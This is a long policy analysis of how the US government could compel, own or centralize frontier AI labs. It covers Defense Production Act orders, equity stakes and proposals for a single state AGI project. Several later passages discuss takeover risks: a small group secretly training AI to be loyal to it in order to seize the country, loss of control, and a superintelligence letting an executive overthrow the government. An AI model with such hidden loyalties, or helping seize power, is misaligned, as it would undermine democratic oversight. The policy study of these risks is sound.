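The most common order under Title I of the Defense Production Act is a priority order, which puts a defense contract ahead of a company's other work. If a lab were short of computing power, it would have to run the government's requests before those of other customers. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, considers this power well established and notes that agencies already use it for software.

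The Title I provision *Priority in contracts and orders* in the U.S. Code also lets the president make any company capable of the work accept a defense contract, and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions seem necessary for national defense. The government rationed aluminum and copper this way during the Korean War and redirected medical supplies during the pandemic. It could conceivably reserve part of a lab's data center for military work. But officials have rarely used the allocation power since the 1950s, so courts have said little about its limits.

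The Defense Production Act limits the president's powers in two ways that matter for AI. Before using them to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that the material is scarce and essential to defense, and that defense needs can't otherwise be met without serious disruption to civilians. The power to give government orders priority also excludes employment contracts, so the government could order a lab to do a job but couldn't use that power to stop the lab's researchers from resigning.

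Biden's 2023 reporting order for AI developers relied only on the government's power to require information under Title VII of the Defense Production Act. The Bureau of Industry and Security then started work on rules for regular reporting, but these hadn't taken effect when Trump repealed the order. The order makes it harder for a lab to argue that the act doesn't cover AI at all, but it is little evidence that the government could use Title I to change what a lab sells.

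### Whether an order could take or change a model

The original act included a power to requisition property, which Congress let lapse on June 30, 1953, according to testimony from the Congressional Research Service (2024). An official who wanted a lab's model weights would therefore have to present the demand as a contract or an allocation.

How well a priority order for a copy of a model worked would depend on what the lab already sells. Anthropic had installed copies of Claude on government systems, so an order for another copy would be for a product it had already supplied. A lab that only offers access over the internet could reply that it doesn't supply weights to anyone. Commerce Department rules let a company reject a priority order for an item it doesn't supply, unless the department directs otherwise.

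Rozenshtein analyzes two other demands, one of which is that the company supply its existing model without the usage terms. The government could argue that the weights are the same and only the contract has changed, and cite the president's power to set conditions on an allocation. The company could argue that its usage terms are part of the service, so a model without them is a new product. Rozenshtein doesn't think either side is certain to win, but thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favors the government.

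The other demand, to retrain the model so that it stops refusing certain requests, looks much more like ordering a new product. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, thinks Congress would have said so clearly if it wanted companies to make things they don't ordinarily supply. Courts are also wary of reading vast powers into vague wording. The Supreme Court had recently struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs, and Rozenshtein expects the same skepticism to count against a retraining order.

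The government could argue that retraining falls under the act's definition of services, which includes developing critical technology. The act also gives the president an express power to compel work, which the FBI lacked in 2015 and 2016 when it tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. In one of those cases, a federal magistrate judge in New York refused the government's request because Congress had chosen not to grant that authority. A lab would probably also argue that its choices about how a model behaves are editorial and therefore protected as free speech. In 2024, the Supreme Court protected some choices about ranking content, but it hasn't decided whether choices about training a model are protected too.

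Courts would therefore probably uphold an order for faster service but probably not an order to retrain a model. They could rule either way on an order to drop usage terms.

A lab might obey an order before a final ruling, because refusing can be a crime. Rozenshtein expects the lab to comply under protest and ask a judge to suspend the order, which can happen within days. Baker points out that officials can often get what they want just by having the power to issue an order. The threat of one didn't sway Anthropic, and Lawfare reported that the administration had apparently dropped it by the end of the week.

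### A law that expires on December 11

Most of the act expires unless Congress renews it. Congress has done so at least 53 times, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The act lapsed for about ten months in 1990 and 1991, and again in October and November 2025.

Most of the act was due to expire on September 30, 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a stopgap spending bill, moves that date to December 11. The president signed the bill in early September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026).

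If Congress lets the Defense Production Act lapse, agencies can't issue new priority contracts or add a priority to an existing ordinary one, according to *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*, a note by the law firm Haynes Boone on the 2025 lapse. They can arguably keep placing priority orders under a contract that already had that status. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* lists four sections of the Act as permanent. These include the sections on reviews of foreign takeovers and voluntary agreements with industry, which would therefore continue, but not the power to demand information.

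A House bill would renew the Defense Production Act until September 2031. It would let the president use Title I only for a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). A president could therefore not use it in an ordinary contract dispute with a lab without first declaring an emergency. The Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41–0 in April, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a Senate version.

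### The steel mills and the price of a taking

A 1952 Supreme Court decision would be an obstacle for a president who wanted to seize a lab outright. During the Korean War, with steelworkers about to strike, President Truman ordered the commerce secretary to take over the mills and keep them running. The owners sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* the court ruled 6–3 that neither the Constitution nor any act of Congress gave Truman that power.

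Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has become the usual guide to such cases. Jackson thought a president's power is strongest when he acts with permission from Congress and weakest when he acts against its wishes. The Defense Production Act included a requisition power, but Truman hadn't followed its procedures, and Congress let the power lapse a year later. A president who seized a lab today by executive order would start from a weak legal position. A few older statutes let the government take over plants that refuse certain military orders, but Congress wrote them for factories and mines.

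Congress could pass a law allowing the seizure. The Fifth Amendment would then require "just compensation", which normally means market value. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, so half the company would have cost $426 billion. That is 14 times the $30.4 billion the Pentagon requested for all its Defense Production Act work in 2027.

Courts can also find a taking when the government leaves the owner with most of the property. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter*, the Supreme Court found a taking where New York required a landlord to accept a small piece of cable television equipment on a roof. It is less clear when compulsory disclosure is a taking. Elon Musk's xAI argued that California had taken its trade secrets by requiring it to describe its training data. According to Lawfare, a federal court refused in March to block the law because xAI hadn't shown that such general descriptions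 threatened any secret, and the company appealed. A federal order to reveal training methods in detail would give a lab a better argument, though the government could reply that it would keep the information confidential.

### The people who write orders and fight over them

Most of the work of writing compulsory orders is a specialized kind of contracting. The Commerce Department runs the priority system and has delegated to the Pentagon the power to rate its own contracts, according to the defense industry association NDIA. *Subpart 11.6* of the federal purchasing rules lists two ratings. A DO order goes ahead of unrated work, and a DX order, for the most urgent programs, goes ahead of both.

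The officials who draft compulsory orders have more influence than their job titles suggest. A company can refuse to supply an unfamiliar product or accept unfamiliar terms unless Commerce directs otherwise, so the Commerce official who drafts that direction helps decide what an order can compel. The official would need to know whether a lab could carry out the order. Few procurement specialists can tell whether stopping a model from refusing a request requires changing a setting or training it again, so a technical adviser could be very useful.

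Gathering information also requires people who can ask precise questions. In November 2026 the Department of War and the Bureau of Industry and Security announced a survey of about 500 manufacturing organizations on barriers to 3D printing, which Newsroom America categorizes under the Defense Production Act. A similar survey of AI labs might cover chips, planned training runs or security. This is probably the most promising use of the act for people who want the government to know more about frontier AI, but Congress could easily interrupt it by missing a deadline.

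Agency lawyers advise on an order before it is issued, and Justice Department litigators defend it afterward. The agency lawyers can do more to change the result. One who explains that a priority order is legally safe but a retraining order isn't may persuade a secretary to ask for less. By the time a litigator gets the case, the secretary may have announced the demand publicly. Both kinds of lawyer can use their experience at law firms that advise companies on the same rules.

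The act also lets the government build a pool of industry executives who volunteer to be called up to serve. A lab executive could be valuable in a shortage of chips or computing power, but might also be allocating those resources among competitors.

### What a shareholding does and doesn't give

A share is primarily a claim on money. Its owner gets part of any dividend (profit the company pays out) and can sell the share at a profit if its value rises. The board of directors decides whether to pay a dividend, and a lab that needs all its cash for chips and data centers may pay none for years.

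Most shares also carry votes. Shareholders elect directors and approve mergers and other major changes, but they don't normally vote on what data a model is trained on, when it is released or who may use it. The directors oversee those decisions and can replace the chief executive. A director nominated by the government has a legal duty to the company and its shareholders, so the government can't simply use the seat to issue instructions.

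A golden share may have little financial value, but it lets its holder veto any decision listed in the company's rules or in a contract. The government can also take warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price.

Three deals from 2025 show how much the terms vary. Most of the details come from *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* (Harrell, 2025).

| Company | What the government received | Its say over the business | Legal route |
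|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | 9.9% of the shares | No board seat, and a promise to vote with the board on most matters | Grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law to bring chipmaking to the US |
| U.S. Steel | A golden share | A say over leaving the US, cutting planned investment or relocating jobs | Review of a Japanese company's takeover |
| MP Materials, a rare earths miner | Shares and warrants for up to 15% | No special veto reported, but the Pentagon guarantees a minimum price and buys the company's magnets | Title III of the Defense Production Act |

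The August 2025 Intel deal is the closest precedent for a government shareholding in an AI company. Intel was already due to receive CHIPS Act grants to build factories in the United States. Under the deal, the Commerce Department paid the money faster and released Intel from many of its obligations in return for shares. The government now owns a tenth of Intel but gave up some of its leverage over what Intel builds. Harrell thinks the deal probably complies with the letter of the law but not its spirit.

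None of the laws behind the three deals clearly authorizes the government to take shares, so officials rely on the laws' broad wording and the companies' consent. Because the companies agreed, they are unlikely to sue, and it isn't obvious who else could. Techdirt's *With Intel, Trump Continues His Race To Violate Every Clause* (2025) argues that consent means little when the government offers a favorable decision in exchange for part of a company. That seems true of the U.S. Steel deal, in which the administration wouldn't allow the takeover without the golden share, but the objection is weaker for a company that wanted the money.

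By the mid-1930s, a federal rescue agency held stakes in about half the country's banks. Since the 1950s, though, the government has usually bought shares only in emergencies and sold them afterward, as it did with General Motors and several banks after the 2008 crisis. A permanent holding in a healthy AI lab would be a bigger change than the Intel deal. A majority holding might also need a new law, because a 1945 act restricts when agencies can acquire companies to act on their behalf.

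### The 2026 talks and the Sanders plan

In June 2026, Trump said the government might acquire stakes in AI companies and that the stakes "could be given to the American public". On June 10 he promised to meet the industry's top "12 or 15 executives" about the idea and said the public would become "very rich". Officials had already held preliminary talks with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic about shares or profit-sharing.

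OpenAI then proposed giving the government 5% of the company, the Financial Times reported on July 2. The stake would have been worth about $42.6 billion, according to Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026), which described the offer as a way to appease Trump. That comes to roughly $125 for each person in the United States. Three weeks later, *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) still said only that OpenAI had reportedly discussed the stake.

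In a New York Times article around the start of June, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government take 50% of the stock of the big AI companies through a "one-time 50 percent tax". He argues that these companies built their models from humanity's books, art, code and research, mostly without permission or payment, so the public should share the wealth and have a say in how the technology develops. Congress has not enacted the plan.

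Sanders' plan would face an immediate legal challenge. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026), a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, argues that calling the measure a tax wouldn't help, because it takes ownership and control of specific property. If the tax label were enough, the post argues, Congress could also take half a house as a tax paid in land. The line between a tax and a taking isn't always clear, but a plan designed partly to gain control of companies looks much more like a taking. Negotiated stakes, such as the government's stake in Intel, would be harder to challenge.

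### What a 10 percent stake in Anthropic could decide

Even a large stake might bring little control, as Anthropic's October 2026 filing to go public shows. Fortune described an unusual structure in which a trust, whose trustees may not directly hold company stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost all other matters, a single share held through a company owned by the seven co-founders carries 50.1% of the vote.

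The remaining shares have 49.9% of the vote between them. If every ordinary share has an equal vote, a government that owned 10% of them would have:

10% × 49.9% = 4.99% of the total vote

| Government's part of the ordinary shares | Its part of the total vote |
|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 5.0% |
| 50% | 25.0% |
| 100% | 49.9% |

A 10% stake therefore couldn't decide any vote that needs a simple majority, because the founders can win even if every other shareholder opposes them. The government also couldn't choose a majority of the directors, because the trust chooses them.

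The government's 10% of the ordinary shares would matter a little more on a question that needed two-thirds of the vote. The founders would then need support from holders of about a third of the ordinary shares, and the government could block them only with allies holding another 57%.

The government's financial claim would be much larger than its vote. If the founders' special share carries almost no right to profits, the government would get about 10% of any dividends or sale proceeds. Its influence could also grow later, because the founders lose their special control once fewer than three of them have been in the holding company for 90 days. If the special share then had no votes, the government would have 10% of the votes and might decide a close vote, though the trust would still elect most of the board.

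The table also shows that taking half of Anthropic's ordinary shares, as in the Sanders plan, would give the government only a quarter of the vote. To gain control, Congress would also have to override the founders' share and the trust, which would add to the compensation claims. A golden share with a veto over model releases would give the government more say over the technology than owning all the ordinary shares.

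### For and against public ownership

Sanders's argument that AI rests on shared human knowledge is appealing, but its limits are unclear. The Volokh Conspiracy points out that almost everything people make depends on earlier knowledge, including houses, refrigerators and books. If companies used creative work illegally, its creators can sue, whereas a government shareholding would not automatically give them anything. The argument seems to support higher taxes on AI profits better than it supports government ownership of particular companies.

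Kalash makes a narrower case that avoids much of this objection, arguing that the public can reasonably ask for something back because AI companies benefit from public computing, energy support, defense contracts and access to chips. Governments could take small non-voting stakes or warrants and put the returns into a public fund. The fund might pay for retraining or university computing, or make payments to citizens as Alaska does from its investment fund. Companies might accept this because a small stake could cost them less than a public backlash or an antitrust case.

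Adam Thierer opposes both versions in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. Thierer sees markets as a process of discovery in which companies try different ideas and customers show which ones work. Once the government owns part of an AI company, officials have to decide which firms deserve support, which technical approaches go ahead and which uses are worthwhile. Thierer thinks this would reduce competition and innovation and threaten free speech. To deal with the risks and share the wealth, Thierer would use broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

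The objection is strong against voting stakes in a few chosen companies but weaker against small, non-voting stakes in every major lab, because whoever manages those stakes would have no technical decisions to make. But recent American practice looks more like what Thierer fears. The administration negotiated each of the three 2025 deals separately, and in one of them it guaranteed prices for a company it partly owns.

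A simple comparison also favors taxes over shareholdings. The federal government already takes 21% of a company's taxable profit. For every $100 of profit that OpenAI earned and paid full tax on, a 5% stake would bring in at most another $3.95, and only if the company paid out all the remaining profit. A stake does have the advantage that it can rise in value long before a company makes a profit, when a profits tax would raise nothing. But the government would have to sell shares to collect that gain, and it could lose out if AI companies turn out to be overvalued.

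### Owning a company and regulating it

Portfolio managers would handle a public stake by valuing the company, negotiating warrants and deciding when to sell. The Development Finance Corporation, a federal agency that invests mainly abroad, already employs people for this kind of work and has clear legal authority to own minority stakes. In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit that the CIA helped set up in 1999, uses government grants to invest in technology companies, but the government owns no shares in In-Q-Tel or those companies. The secretary of defense manages the Defense Production Act's fund, but the role is mainly accounting. The House bill would give the fund's manager a larger part in decisions and would set terms for equity investments.

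These jobs require financial skill more than knowledge of AI, and they lead naturally to work at banks and investment firms. The managers of a passive fund would have almost no influence over models, because the fund is kept passive to prevent such influence. Someone who wants to affect how a lab behaves would probably do better in a regulatory office.

Government directors on a company's board could learn about a training run or a safety problem before any regulator and question the chief executive directly. There would be very few of these posts, and the government's deal with Intel created none. A director who thought a new model was too dangerous to sell could argue for delay inside the company, but might not be free to share its confidential plans with a regulator.

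The conflict of interest would affect even people who never deal with the shares. Suppose the government had accepted 5% of OpenAI, and a CAISI evaluator found a problem serious enough to delay a new model. If the company's value fell by 10%, the public's stake would lose about $4.3 billion, more than 400 times CAISI's annual budget. The evaluator's superiors might have an honest reason to doubt the finding, but outsiders couldn't be sure that money hadn't influenced them. This conflict could arise within the Commerce Department, which negotiated the Intel deal and houses both CAISI and the bureau that restricted Anthropic's models.

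The bias could work against competitors too. If the government owned part of OpenAI and none of Anthropic, restricting an Anthropic model could raise the value of the government's shares. Equal stakes in every lab would remove that incentive, but officials would still have a reason to avoid any rule that hurt the whole industry.

Kalash proposes a separate public fund, run by people outside the ministries that regulate and buy AI. The fund would have few or no votes in the companies, and any board seats would go to independent directors with a purely financial role. The companies would get no protection from antitrust, liability or safety law, and agencies would still have to buy AI through open competition. These rules are sensible, but an executive order wouldn't secure them, because the next president could change it. Congress would need to put the fund's independence into law and give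 its managers some protection from dismissal. Even then, a president who had promised voters a payment from AI profits would have a political reason to keep share prices high.

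## A single state-run project to build the most advanced AI

In a state-run project, the government would bring the leading researchers, their chips and their model weights into one effort, and officials would control funding, training, custody, release and use. By contrast, a government that owns shares in several labs still depends on them to build the models. The United States had not started a state-run project of this kind by December 2026. The administration's website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, prominently features the Genesis Mission, which doesn't train frontier models.

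Supporters of a single state-run project mostly have in mind AI more capable than today's. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI at least as good as people at every kind of mental work. Superintelligence here has its older meaning of AI far beyond that level, though the government now uses the word for all AI.

### Four versions of the idea

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for such a project in June 2024 in a long online essay, *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter "The Project", he predicted that some form of government AGI project would exist by 2027 or 2028. He expected a frightening demonstration, such as an AI that helps novices make bioweapons, or the discovery of Chinese spies in the labs, to persuade officials that no startup could handle superintelligence. The leading labs would then merge more or less "voluntarily" (his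 quotation marks), and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The project might legally be a joint venture between labs, cloud companies and the government, which would deal with it much as the Pentagon deals with Boeing.

Aschenbrenner was half right by the end of 2026. Alarm about hacking did lead the US government to intervene that June, but the government acted through a letter about two models, and the labs still compete with each other.

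In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. This was the first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress*. The commission proposed that Congress let agencies sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and that the secretary of defense give the AI supply chain DX, the top priority rating. The recommendation names no site, commander or agency to run the program, so the proposal resembles a very large procurement program despite its name. A year later, the commission's top recommendation was a new federal body for economic statecraft, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*.

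The most detailed plan, *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), came in April 2025 from Gladstone AI, a company that advises on AI and national security. It draws on a year of work and interviews with more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers, former intelligence officers and data center builders. Harris and Harris examine how such a project could succeed or fail, and they recommend doing much of the security work even if the government never starts one.

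In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (August 2026), security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders propose nationalizing the two labs if they fail in a financial crash. Schneier and Sanders doubt that the labs can ever make a lasting profit, because models are expensive to train, lose their value within months and face free competitors. They would turn the labs' research arms into something like national laboratories and run the data centers like public water or electric utilities. They want useful public AI and reject the race to AGI.

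| | Aschenbrenner | The commission | Harris and Harris | Schneier and Sanders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Keep a decisive weapon under government command | Reach AGI before China | Prevent theft, sabotage and loss of control | Save useful labs that fail financially |
| Form | Joint venture of labs, cloud companies and government | Federal program that contracts with companies | Partnership under the Energy Department | Public laboratories and public utilities |
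| Money | Congress, in the trillions | Congress | Investors for the models; Congress for security, control and oversight | Congress for research; users' fees for computing |
| Staff | A few hundred researchers at a secure site | Not specified | Vetted researchers at remote sites | Public employees on civil service pay |
| Release | Military uses first, civilian products later | Not specified | Sale of models that are safe to sell | Open models for public use |

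A crash would make the last plan much cheaper, since the government would owe owners far less for a failing company than for a thriving one. But by the time a lab failed, many of its best researchers might have left, and those who stayed would take a large pay cut under Schneier and Sanders's proposal.

### How the Manhattan Project worked

The Manhattan Project had a slow start. Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about the bomb in 1939, and the government set up a committee on uranium. But the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for a $6,000 grant. Leo Szilard, who drafted Einstein's letter, thought officials had wasted at least a year.

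The Army took charge of the Manhattan Project in 1942 and chose General Leslie Groves of the Corps of Engineers to run it. Groves controlled the money, sites, contracts and security, under a small committee of officials and scientists. Robert Oppenheimer directed the research at Los Alamos and answered to Groves.

Most of the Manhattan Project's work was industrial. DuPont built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, while Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman ran uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The project employed about 125,000 people at its peak, most of whom didn't know what they were making. It cost about $2 billion through the end of 1945, or some $35 billion in today's prices. Los Alamos, where the famous physicists worked, accounted for only about 4% of that, and the plants for most of the rest. An AI project would probably also spend far more on data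 centers than on researchers.

Groves kept the secret from most of the government too. Vice President Truman didn't know about the bomb, and only a handful of congressional leaders knew what the money was for. In 1945 the secretary of war set up an Interim Committee to advise on the bomb and on nuclear energy after the war. Four physicists advised the committee, but they weren't full members and their advice wasn't binding. Congress later moved the program to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which took over at the start of 1947.

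The comparison with AI has serious limits. No company sold atomic bombs in 1942, so Groves did not have to merge competitors or cut off customers. He could also hide his plants, whereas everyone Harris and Harris consulted agreed that China would notice the power consumption of a superintelligence data center. The Manhattan Project also had a clear endpoint, a working bomb, while a team building ever more capable models would have to decide for itself when to stop. Gibbons (2026) argues more broadly in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

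### What it would cost

Today's private spending on AI is much larger than the Manhattan Project, even relative to the economy. Harris and Harris cite an estimate that the largest cloud and data center companies would spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, mostly for AI. They equate that to almost 20% of discretionary spending, the part of the federal budget that Congress sets each year. At the start of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together planned to spend about $650 billion that year.

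US national income (GDP) is about $32 trillion a year, and the federal government spends about $7.4 trillion. To match the 2026 plans, it would need:

$650 billion ÷ $32 trillion ≈ 2.0% of GDP

$650 billion ÷ $7.4 trillion ≈ 8.8% of federal spending

| Annual spending | Share of GDP | Share of federal spending |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project in its peak year | About 0.4% | About 1% |
| $300 billion (private estimate for 2025) | 0.9% | 4.1% |
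| $650 billion (private plans for 2026) | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| $1 trillion | 3.1% | 13.5% |

At its peak, the Manhattan Project took a share of the economy that would equal about $130 billion a year today, a fifth of what the companies plan to spend in 2026. Aschenbrenner's "trillions" would be a much larger commitment. He cites the pandemic as a precedent, when Congress approved spending worth more than 10% of GDP within weeks, but that was emergency relief and went mainly to households and businesses.

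These figures probably overstate what a project would need. Much of the private spending goes to chips that serve paying customers, and one merged lab wouldn't train several similar models at once. But secure buildings and guarded supply chains would add to the cost.

Harris and Harris doubt that Congress would fund the whole project before a disaster, and after one it might be too late to build securely. They would keep private investors and give them a share of the profits from any model the project could safely sell. If two labs worth $900 billion and $600 billion merged, for example, investors in the first might get 60% of those profits. The government would pay for security, research on controlling the AI, and oversight, which investors have little reason to fund. It would use "no-year" money, which an agency can keep after the fiscal year ends, so that a budget fight in Congress wouldn't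 stop the work.

Supporters want a single state-run project partly because commercial pressure makes labs hurry. Raising money for it from investors who get paid only when a model goes on sale would bring that pressure back, because they would push for an early release.

### Sites, spies and staff

Security determines much of the project's physical design. Harris and Harris report that teams studying whether an existing data center could be made secure enough had concluded, at least provisionally, that it couldn't. The project would therefore need a new one far from cities, where spies would find it harder to watch the building and an attack would hurt fewer people. The servers would stand well away from the walls because spies can learn what a computer is doing from the signals it gives off. Harris and Harris also describe an attack costing about $20,000 that could shut down a multibillion-dollar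 facility for six months, and a fix that would cost a few hundred thousand dollars.

The authors think stronger defenses wouldn't be enough and that the project would also need an offensive team to disrupt Chinese spying and slow China's AI work. That would make it an arm of the intelligence services from the start, and they accept that it could escalate a conflict. They argue that the present race carries the same danger, though China could more easily treat sabotage by a declared government project as a hostile act.

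The researchers would be harder to replace than the buildings. One senior lab researcher said that well over half of the researchers at the labs were born abroad and that many were Chinese nationals. The project would investigate its staff's families and travel, monitor their communications and inspect their phones. Because ordinary clearances are slow, private firms would do background checks, and an executive order would let the labs dismiss anyone who failed the checks. The government would also expand a program that lets national laboratories employ foreigners in some sensitive jobs.

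Their evidence that China has penetrated the labs comes largely from unnamed people, and key passages are blacked out, so outsiders can't judge how serious the problem is. The proposed screening could also do great harm. The authors say Chinese intelligence puts pressure on people of Chinese descent, including US citizens, and they acknowledge that screening would face constitutional obstacles. If screening became a test of ancestry, it would be unjust and would drive away people the project needs.

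Researchers could also decline to move to a guarded site in the middle of the country, and the government couldn't use the Defense Production Act's priority power to draft them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how the government might instead recruit them indirectly, by using the act to claim so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model. Ambitious researchers would then have only the state project to join. Whether the law allows this is disputed.

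### Who would give the orders

Aschenbrenner wants a chain of command like the military's, with Congress involved and Senate confirmation for key officials. Harris and Harris think the Energy Department would probably have to own the project because it knows about large facilities, security and nuclear weapons. But most of the energy, defense and security specialists they interviewed, including some inside the government, didn't think the government could run it well from day to day. The labs' own staff would therefore build the AI, while the department supervised them and kept a close watch on security, control of the AI, and the chain of command.

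The project could borrow some practices from the nuclear system. Several people might have to approve a major decision independently, and commanders could make a few narrow decisions without waiting for the president. An AI system accepts far more kinds of instruction than a missile does, so the project would also need a way to check the prompts that staff give it. If tests showed that a model was very persuasive, nobody would be allowed to use it alone. Overseers would talk directly to researchers, because dozens of people in government and the labs told Harris and Harris that company policy teams filter what officials learn.

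The proposals give the least detail about public release. Aschenbrenner expects companies to develop civilian products once the danger has passed, as Boeing used its experience with bombers to build the 707 airliner. Harris and Harris call for an "offramp" that would put new abilities on the market without endangering security, but leave its design to others. Under either plan, someone inside the project would decide when the public got a better model, and no competitor could force that decision by releasing one first.

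### One project or several

Hadshar and Davidson's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines whether merging the labs would help. It compares one project with several on racing, theft and the concentration of power. Forethought, an organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, published the note.

Competition gives labs a reason to hurry and neglect safety. Merging them into one project would remove most of this competition within the West, though teams within the project would still compete to some extent. The merger would also end useful competition, in which labs inspect one another's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. Regulation might reduce the harmful competition without a merger.

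A single project could lengthen or shorten the American lead over China. A longer lead would give the United States more time to spend on safety near the end of the race. Suppose the United States is 24 months from AGI and China is 36 months away. If pooling the West's chips saves six months, the lead grows from 12 months to 18. But if China merges its own labs in response and saves nine months, the lead falls to nine. Bureaucracy could also slow the American project, and a government that had merged its labs to beat China would find it politically harder to pause.

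A merger would leave fewer places to steal from. If three labs each had an independent 20% chance of losing their weights in a year, the chance of at least one theft would be:

1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%

A single project would be safer than three separate labs even if its greater value attracted better spies and raised its risk of theft to 40%. But the government could also help the three labs protect themselves. If that cut each lab's risk to 10%, the chance of at least one theft would be about 27%, below the single project's 40%. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why Hadshar and Davidson don't treat security as a decisive argument for merging. A merger seems more likely to stop theft by terrorists and weaker states than theft by China, which has the skill and the motive to keep trying.

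Their main objection is that a single project would concentrate too much power. It would have more resources than any one lab, and no competitor with the knowledge to expose its misconduct. It would have little need to sell its best models, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would also work much more closely with the White House than several companies could. They fear that a small group could use the project to seize control of the country, perhaps by secretly training the AI to be loyal to that group. Congress could require the project to share its models and limit what else it does, but a project that had already become very powerful might ignore those rules.

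In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic could refuse the department's terms and sue only because it was a separate business. A lab inside a state-run project would have no contract to refuse, and an employee who objected could lose both their job and their security clearance.

Hadshar and Davidson conclude that centralizing is "probably net bad", but they hold this view loosely. "If you are very confident that centralizing would be good," they write, "you shouldn't be." They list several ways they could be wrong:

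- only a single project might be able to get good enough security;
- regulation might fail to slow the race among Western labs;
- China might not speed up much in response;
- somebody might design reliable checks on a single project;
- the danger of losing control of AI might be large enough to outweigh the danger of concentrated power.

They put the chance of a catastrophe from AI that pursues the wrong goals below 10%, a lower estimate than many people who work on the problem give, and a reader with a much higher estimate could reasonably reach the opposite conclusion. They also think that getting a good version of either arrangement matters more than which one is chosen.

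Some designs fall in between. A central project might only train and safety-test the base models, then share models close to the best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. Or the labs could stay separate but need a central body's approval to train a much more capable model.

### If a company had the same power

Aschenbrenner replies that private labs could concentrate power just as badly. Once AI does most of a lab's research, a chief executive may not need many employees to cooperate, and a superintelligence could give the executive the means to overthrow the government. Elections, courts and generals who refuse illegal orders have long restrained American governments, whereas he writes that labs' special governance structures "collapsed the first time they were tested". He also points out that nobody tries to restrain the government's nuclear arsenal by giving companies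 their own.

This argument is strongest if one lab gets far ahead, perhaps because its AI rapidly improves itself. Labs would no longer check one another, and the choice would be between one private project and one public project. An elected government has a much better claim to that power than a chief executive does. Hadshar and Davidson take the danger seriously, but they think the government could prevent it without a merger. For example, it could require the leading lab to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model.

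The reply is weaker while several labs remain close in capability. A company with a dangerous model still has competitors and is subject to a government with police and courts. If the government owned the only such model, it would control the model as well as the police and courts. Harris and Harris, who are far more open to a project, warn that a political appointee on a four-year term might end up with more power than any leader in history. The case for merging the labs now therefore seems weak, but there is a good case for preparing to act if one of them pulls far ahead. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, a paper from RAND, a policy institute, similarly advises the United States to spend money on keeping its options open and to prepare emergency plans. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would lose its independence in a merger.

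Aschenbrenner also thinks centralization will happen regardless of what anyone prefers. Hadshar and Davidson disagree, arguing that rising costs will reduce the number of labs, but not necessarily to one. If a frontier model costs $100 billion to develop and the market is worth $250 billion, two labs that split the market equally can both make a profit.

An internationally shared project could spread control more widely. Aschenbrenner suggests an alliance of democracies modeled on the 1943 Quebec Agreement, in which Britain and the United States pooled their atomic work and promised not to use the bomb without each other's consent. Britain would contribute Google DeepMind, and Japan and South Korea their chip industries. Other countries would share in the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects. The partners could check one another, but only if the host country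 couldn't keep the weights for itself. The Quebec Agreement isn't an encouraging precedent, because Congress cut Britain off from most American atomic secrets in 1946.

### Safety features for such a project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralize AGI development, but asks how to make a centralized project less dangerous. Hastings-Woodhouse announces four priorities but describes three. The first is to keep measuring how hard it is to make AI reliably do what people intend. The second is to remain able to give up the race. The third is to plan from the start for what happens after the project succeeds, including how to use its advantage without resorting to violence or provoking an attack.

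Seven safety features follow from these priorities:

1. Technical teams report to leaders on a fixed schedule, whenever computing power grows by a set amount, and whenever a model shows an ability on a list of dangers.
2. Staff and the president can both stop a training run.
3. A board of technical experts approves or blocks major steps.
4. One team audits the project's safety work, and another estimates the risk of catastrophe.
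5. A separate division tracks rival countries' progress and plans for crises, including the theft of the weights or an attempted coup inside the project.
6. A national laboratory develops ways to verify international limits on AI.
7. The board sets limits on how far AI may speed up the project's own research.

The reporting rule depends heavily on the threshold. The paper compares the companies' practices at the time. OpenAI retested its models each time effective computing power doubled, Anthropic each time it quadrupled, and Google DeepMind each time it grew sixfold. Effective computing power is a measure that includes better methods as well as more chips. Over a hundredfold increase, OpenAI would test six times, Anthropic three times and Google DeepMind twice. A project expecting sudden new abilities would want to test at least as often as OpenAI did.

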